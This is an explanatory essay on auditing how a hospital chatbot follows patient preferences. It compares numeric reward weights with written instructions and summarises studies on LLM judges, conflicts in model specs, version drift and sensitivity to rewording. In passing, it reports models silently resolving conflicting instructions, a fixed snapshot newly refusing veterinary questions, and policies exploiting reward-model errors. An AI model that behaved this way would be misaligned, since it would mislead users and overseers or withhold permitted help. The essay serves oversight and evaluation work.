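ChatGPT users do much of the translation themselves, because they decide which preferences to choose as settings and which to write as custom instructions. The graded settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji don't cover plainness, length or softening, so the patient would have to write those three preferences as text.

OpenAI's programming interface also has a verbosity setting, which explicit written instructions override. If a translator picks "low" and also passes on the patient's own words, those words should therefore decide the length, and the setting should matter only where they don't address length. A system that converted the phrase and then deleted it would lose this protection.

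### Showing the settings to the user

Every step in the translation can fail without a visible sign in the answer. A patient who sees only a short, cool explanation of the letter can't tell whether the system misread "do not soften", chose the wrong number or wrote badly. A panel that shows "warmth: 2" makes the misreading obvious.

A number is often not enough, because the user also has to know what the control does. Mallavarapu and Gu treat each slider in DimSteer as a hypothesis that may be mislabelled or irrelevant. Each slider shows sample text from both of its ends beside the label, and the user can reset it with one click. It also has a tag showing how much of the variation between drafts it accounts for, which a user could easily mistake for a measure of how reliable the label is.

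Users can also correct settings by talking to the system. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, someone asks the route planner to "quickly" find something, and the model interprets this as a request for a short route. In another, the model treats "find a place" as an extra stop, although the user meant to have lunch at the shopping mall already on the list. Both times, the user notices the error and explains it in the next message. Yuan and colleagues present these as demonstrations and don't report how often users notice errors.

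A clear display can also win people's trust even if it is wrong. In Sethuraman and colleagues' study, 24 people rated how understandable the written rules were, and the better model averaged 6.35 out of 7. The robot did not act on the weights during the study, so participants judged only the wording. *From Weights to Words* (2026) works in the opposite direction, inferring people's preferences from their choices and describing them in text. For films, participants preferred summaries that also drew on their written feedback, even though the feedback did not improve predictions of their other choices.

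The patient's display should therefore show the leftover sentence in its original wording, next to the plainness and length settings. A panel with only sliders would look complete even if the system had dropped the condition about the daughter. A sample opening, such as "Your kidneys are working at under a third of the normal rate", would let the patient check the result without knowing what an 8 for plainness means.

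## What an auditor can check in each interface

Suppose the patient complains that the hospital's chatbot played down the test result. An auditor, who may work for the hospital, the developer or a regulator, opens the log and finds either a weight vector or the patient's sentence. A program can store, compare and limit the numbers in a vector, but which record is better depends on whether the auditor needs to read the instruction, reproduce its result, test its effect or enforce limits on it.

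### Reading the instruction

An auditor can search a million logged vectors for every user who set warmth to zero. But to interpret the numbers, the auditor needs to know the axes, the reward models behind them and the scale of their scores, since rescaling a reward model can change which answer the same vector selects. An axis named "plainness" measures whatever its reward model learned to score, which few people can inspect.

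Anyone can read the patient's written preference and object to it, including the patient, the doctor and the hospital's lawyer. A version history shows who changed the wording and when. But people who agree on the wording may still disagree about which answers comply with it.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and asked five open models whether answers from real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%.

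Lawyers narrow such disputes with canons, which are rules of thumb for reading statutes. He et al. turned 12 canons into prompts. One tells the judge to stay close to the text, and another tells it to follow the rule's purpose. The researchers tested the canons on five of the most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations. The judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no canon to follow.

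The researchers also had a model rewrite vague rules until different readings led to the same verdict. "Your response must discourage and oppose torture" became "Your response must not promote or condone torture", with the rest of the list almost unchanged. The measure of disagreement, which is zero when all readings agree, fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, yet a neutral account of torture in a medieval trial satisfies the new rule and breaks the original. Rewriting could weaken the patient's rule in the same way. Judges would rarely disagree about whether an answer followed "include the kidney function figure", but an answer could include the figure and add that it is nothing to worry about.

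*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), drawing on the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Cass Sunstein, recommends another legal tool, precedent, in which approved examples settle what a rule leaves open. The patient's rule could come with two examples, "under a third of the normal rate" marked as acceptable and "somewhat reduced" marked as a breach. The patient could read and contest these examples too.

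### Conflicts between written rules

Two clear rules can still conflict. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) looks for conflicts in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. One principle requires the model to leave unchanged any part of a text that the user didn't ask it to edit. Another requires that code run. If a user asks the model to add comments to a program that contains a syntax error and to reply only with code, the model can't satisfy both principles.

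VeriSpec uses a language model to split the Model Spec into 405 rules, group related ones and search each group for a concrete situation in which no answer could satisfy two rules at once. It reported 13 conflicts, of which the researchers confirmed five, at $11.12 per confirmed conflict. Nobody knows how many it missed, and it compares only rules with the same level of authority.

An auditor can also look for problems in models' behavior. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph that promises a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Answers from twelve Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

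Five of the models came from OpenAI, so the researchers could check them against the Model Spec. All five failed the check on 1.1% of random requests and on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly with one another. When several quite different answers all break the rules, the rules themselves are a likely cause, and the researchers found contradictions and ambiguous wording in such cases.

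The three language models that did the checking agreed only moderately (κ = 0.42). In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the resulting curriculum because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet found a breach because the curriculum omitted well-established theories. The patient's rule is similarly unclear about whether leaving out the likely course of the disease counts as softening.

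Xie and colleagues object that models' behaviour is only indirect evidence about the text. Models may disagree because of their training rather than the text, and if they all resolve a contradiction in the same way, no disagreement appears. An auditor therefore has reason to both read the text and test the models, because the two methods find different faults.

Users seldom learn that their instructions conflict. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added direct contradictions to 100 detailed requests, such as asking for an email of exactly five sentences and at least ten. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the tested models, told the user about the conflict in 45% of cases. Yet when asked directly whether a request contained a conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified conflicts well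 (an F1 score of 87.3%). Newer models may mention conflicts more often, but an auditor can't infer from a fluent answer that the instructions were compatible.

A model steered by numeric weights also settles conflicts without telling the user, but an auditor can calculate the trade-offs from the logged weights. With weights of 0.6 on plainness and 0.2 on warmth, a gain of 0.2 in plainness adds 0.12 to the weighted score, which outweighs the 0.10 lost when warmth falls by 0.5. With a written preference, the auditor has to infer such trade-offs from many answers.

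### Reproducing an answer

To reproduce an answer, the auditor needs the same input, the same model and some allowance for randomness. Either interface can log its input exactly. Getting the same model is harder, because providers replace models every few months.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) tested how changing the model version affects responses to the same instruction. Models rated papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, using the official review form. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share rated on the accept side was 52 percentage points lower with a later version of Claude Opus than with an earlier one. For Gemini, the drop was 53 points on 60 papers. Rerunning the same version moved at most five papers.

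Guo then told the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted and to rate accordingly. Claude Opus 4.6 put 92% of 24 papers on the accept side, and Opus 5.5 put 12%, so the standard changed between versions even with a number in the instruction. The two versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on another 57 papers, which suggests that the update mostly moved the threshold. This is one preprint about a task that depends unusually heavily on judgement, and a preference about tone may drift less. But a preference such as "do not soften" also depends on a threshold, which an update could move.

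A model can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues questioned ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Fixing the version helps but may not be enough. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model, which Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot, began to refuse two veterinary questions between June and August and changed how often it reasoned before answering. The paper recommends recording the date and the answers to a fixed set of test questions, along with the model's name.

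This problem affects both interfaces, because a language model also turns the weight vector into an answer. With numeric weights, a developer can at least save the reward models and get the same score for an old answer years later. An auditor of written preferences can do the same by saving an open judge model, so repeatable scores aren't unique to numeric weights.

### Testing the effect of a change

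A small change to a numeric weight is easy to define, so an auditor can make one and measure the effect. With a written preference, the auditor first has to check that rewording it without changing its meaning has little effect. For example, "Do not soften bad news" and "give me bad news straight" should produce much the same answers.

The most detailed evidence on rewording concerns LLM judges. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert et al., 2026) tested five versions of each judging prompt on five models and 12 datasets. For example, one version asked whether a response was understandable, and another asked whether it was clear and easy to comprehend. The paper measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

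| Condition | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|
| Models, same wording, almost no randomness | 0.89 |
| People, different wordings | 0.80 |
| Models, different wordings, whether an answer rests on its evidence | 0.69 |
| Models, different wordings, average over the kinds of judgement | 0.40 |
| Models, same wording, ordinary randomness (temperature 0.7) | 0.39 |
| Models, different wordings, overall quality of a dialogue | 0.26 |

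Rewording reduced the models' agreement far more than people's, especially for subjective qualities. In the second-to-last row, however, ordinary randomness alone reduced agreement about as much as rewording did, so an auditor who compares paraphrases without also repeating the original wording would mistake noise for an effect of the wording. The paraphrases also weren't perfectly equivalent. People rated the pairs 76 out of 100 for how far they set the same task. For example, a response can be understandable without being easy.

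Other studies found smaller effects. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), rewording the questions reliably shifted a model's choices in 10% of comparisons, while changing the setting the model worked in did so in 37%. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts once each and found no reliable shift in four models, though it warns that other rewordings might have an effect. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) described the same simulated person in three ways, and scores moved by 1.3 to 13.3 points, depending on the model and the experiment. None of these studies reworded a preference about how an answer should read, so the size of the effect for the patient's sentence is unknown.

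A judge's verdict on a rule can depend as much on the surrounding rules as on the rule's wording. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judge models 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from the Model Spec. Each judge saw either a single rule or all of them, and in the second case gave a verdict on each. The verdicts differed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, and the judge was nearly always more lenient when it saw the full set. In one conversation, a parent asked about melatonin for a ten-year-old, and the assistant suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against regulated advice when it judged that rule alone, but found no breach of any rule when it judged the whole set.

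Liao and colleagues also compared the verdict on the whole set of rules with the verdicts on each rule separately. The two conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Part of this growth may come from errors in the separate verdicts. A judge that wrongly reports a breach 1% of the time would flag 44% of faultless answers after 57 separate questions (1 − 0.99⁵⁷ ≈ 0.44). The study has no correct answers to check the verdicts against, so it can't show which were right. An auditor can therefore find that a rule passes or fails depending on how many other rules are judged with it.

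An auditor can also check which parts of an answer a slider inside the model influenced, when a system such as Malleable Prompting, by Zhang and colleagues, highlights them.

### Enforcing limits

A program can check a weight vector before the model runs. It can reject negative weights, which would reverse the effect of a safety expert, and it can require a minimum weight on harmlessness. That minimum is easy to verify, but it doesn't guarantee harmless outputs.

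In an example with invented scores, a patient with weak kidneys asks how many extra painkillers are safe. One answer names a dose without any warning and scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. The other declines to name a dose, explains why and gives a phone number to call. It scores 0.4 for helpfulness and 1.0 for harmlessness. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, the dangerous answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.58. The safe answer scores higher only if the harmlessness weight is above about 0.43.

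A developer might therefore set the floor at 0.45. If a new harmlessness model then gives scores half as large, the safe answer needs a harmlessness weight above 0.6 to win. The dangerous answer would win again at 0.45, even though every logged vector would still meet the floor.

A developer can instead withhold any answer whose harmlessness score is below a minimum. This limits each answer directly, but it is only as reliable as the reward model's scores. A policy trained on the same reward model may have learned to exploit its mistakes, so a separate model should do the check.

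Written preferences are harder to limit because their wording may not show the harm. "Kill the warnings" looks alarming but might refer to warnings from a computer program. "My doctor says warnings upset me, so please leave them out" is polite, but a model that obeys it might omit an important warning about painkillers. A keyword filter would probably flag the first request and allow the second.

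Janus is an example of how this risk can arise from training. Its system messages treat harmlessness as one preference among others, so whoever writes the message can also specify how cautious the model should be. Lee and colleagues checked their system messages for safety, which suggests that the training included few examples of refusing a harmful one. They also tested Janus for toxic text on 10,000 prompts and for social bias, and report no loss of harmlessness. Those benchmarks measure a model's general tendencies and are weak evidence of how it behaves when the preference itself is harmful.

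A provider can restrict who writes the text, as with the safety configs described earlier, but that doesn't scale to a hospital where every patient types a preference. The Model Spec instead ranks its sections by authority, so that a top-level rule overrides a user's preference. Again, an auditor has to test whether the model follows that ranking. Some of the rules that Liao and colleagues' judges read more leniently in the full set were top-level, including the rule to act within an agreed scope.

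### An audit of weights

For a hospital chatbot with three axes, an auditor could run a sweep in five steps.

1. Record the versions of the policy and the reward models, and choose 200 letters, including some with very bad news.
2. Cover the possible vectors in steps of 0.2, which gives 21 settings, and generate three answers per letter at each. This makes 12,600 answers.
3. Score every answer with the reward models from training, with reward models from another source, and with simple counts such as words and unexplained medical terms.
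4. For each move of 0.2 from one axis to another, check that the scores shift in the right direction, both on average and letter by letter.
5. Have a clinician read the worst-scoring answers at each setting, and repeat the sweep after every update.

The fourth step needs care when axes are correlated. The formula for the target policy implies that moving a little weight from axis 2 to axis 1 changes the average of any quantity f at the rate

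Cov(f, r₁ − r₂) / β,

where Cov is the covariance over the policy's answers to a prompt, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. If f is the gap r₁ − r₂, the rate is the variance of that gap divided by β, which is never negative. The average gap therefore can't shrink. But if f is r₁ alone, the rate is (Var(r₁) − Cov(r₁, r₂)) / β, which can be negative.

Suppose plainness scores have a standard deviation of 1, warmth scores have one of 3, and their correlation is 0.9. Their covariance, 2.7, then exceeds the variance of plainness, 1, so moving weight from warmth to plainness lowers the plainness score. An auditor who expects every score to rise with its own weight would report a fault in a policy that works as designed. A better warning sign is a fall in the plainness score minus the warmth score as weight moves toward plainness.

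The sweep would miss anything without an axis, including softening, and it can't test the condition about the daughter. It could also miss a mistake that both sets of reward models share, such as a preference for confident wording. Even 12,600 answers provide little evidence about rare dangers. If none were dangerous and all were independent, the true rate would probably be below 0.03%. But the 63 answers to each letter have a lot in common, and counting each letter only once raises the limit to 1.5%.

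### An audit of written preferences

An audit of "do not soften bad news" can use the same 200 letters.

1. Collect ten wordings of the rule, including the original, and let people who did not write them replace any that change its meaning.
2. Add "soften bad news slightly", "soften bad news a lot", a version with the exception for the daughter, and a prompt that doesn't mention the subject.
3. Generate three answers per letter for each of the 14 prompts, or 8,400 in all.
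4. Check the judge. Clinicians label 300 answers, and the judge should agree with them about as often as they agree with one another. It should also reverse its verdicts under the opposite criterion, since some reward models ignore the criterion they receive.
5. Ask the judge about one rule at a time, in several wordings, with as little randomness as possible, and take the majority verdict.

Subasic and colleagues found that a selective version of that last step kept 86% of the gain in stability from using all five wordings, at about twice the cost of one wording instead of five times. The auditor then compares the results. These figures are invented:

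| Prompt | Answers that state the result directly |
|---|---|
| Original wording, three separate runs | 83%, 84%, 85% |
| All ten wordings | 76% to 90% |
| "Soften bad news slightly" | 79% |
| "Soften bad news a lot" | 31% |
| Nothing on the subject | 58% |

The rule clearly works here, because every wording of it beats the prompt without the rule. "A lot" also has a clear effect. The result for "slightly" falls within the range of the ten wordings, so a patient who chose that word could not rely on it to make a difference. The separate runs show that randomness explains little of the spread between wordings.

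This audit would miss phrasings nobody thought to include, such as those of a frightened patient writing in a second language. It would also miss cases where the model and the judge both misread "a little slow" as direct. And it tests the rule alone, while a real system message may contain twenty others.

Even a well-checked judge can raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 2% of answers soften the news and the judge classifies 90% of each kind of answer correctly. It will correctly flag 1.8% of all answers and wrongly flag 9.8%, so about five in six flags are false alarms. Someone has to read the flagged answers before the hospital can report a rate.

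### Two questions for the log

The patient complained about an answer that described the kidneys as "a little slow", and the hospital log contains the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The auditor can confirm that the weights were within their limits, rerun the model with them, and show that the answer scored well for plainness. These checks don't address the complaint, because no axis covers softening. If the log instead contains the patient's written preference, the auditor or the patient can compare it with the answer and see the breach in a minute, without a reward model.

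A regulator might ask instead whether any of the hospital's 100,000 patients had made the chatbot less cautious. A single database query can answer that if preferences are stored as vectors, but if they are written as sentences, someone has to run a judge over all of them. If ten patients wrote such a preference and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the regulator receives about 1,000 false alarms along with the ten real cases. Numbers are therefore easier to audit when the question concerns many people's settings and the vector has an axis for the trait. The written sentence is usually better evidence of whether one person got what they asked for.
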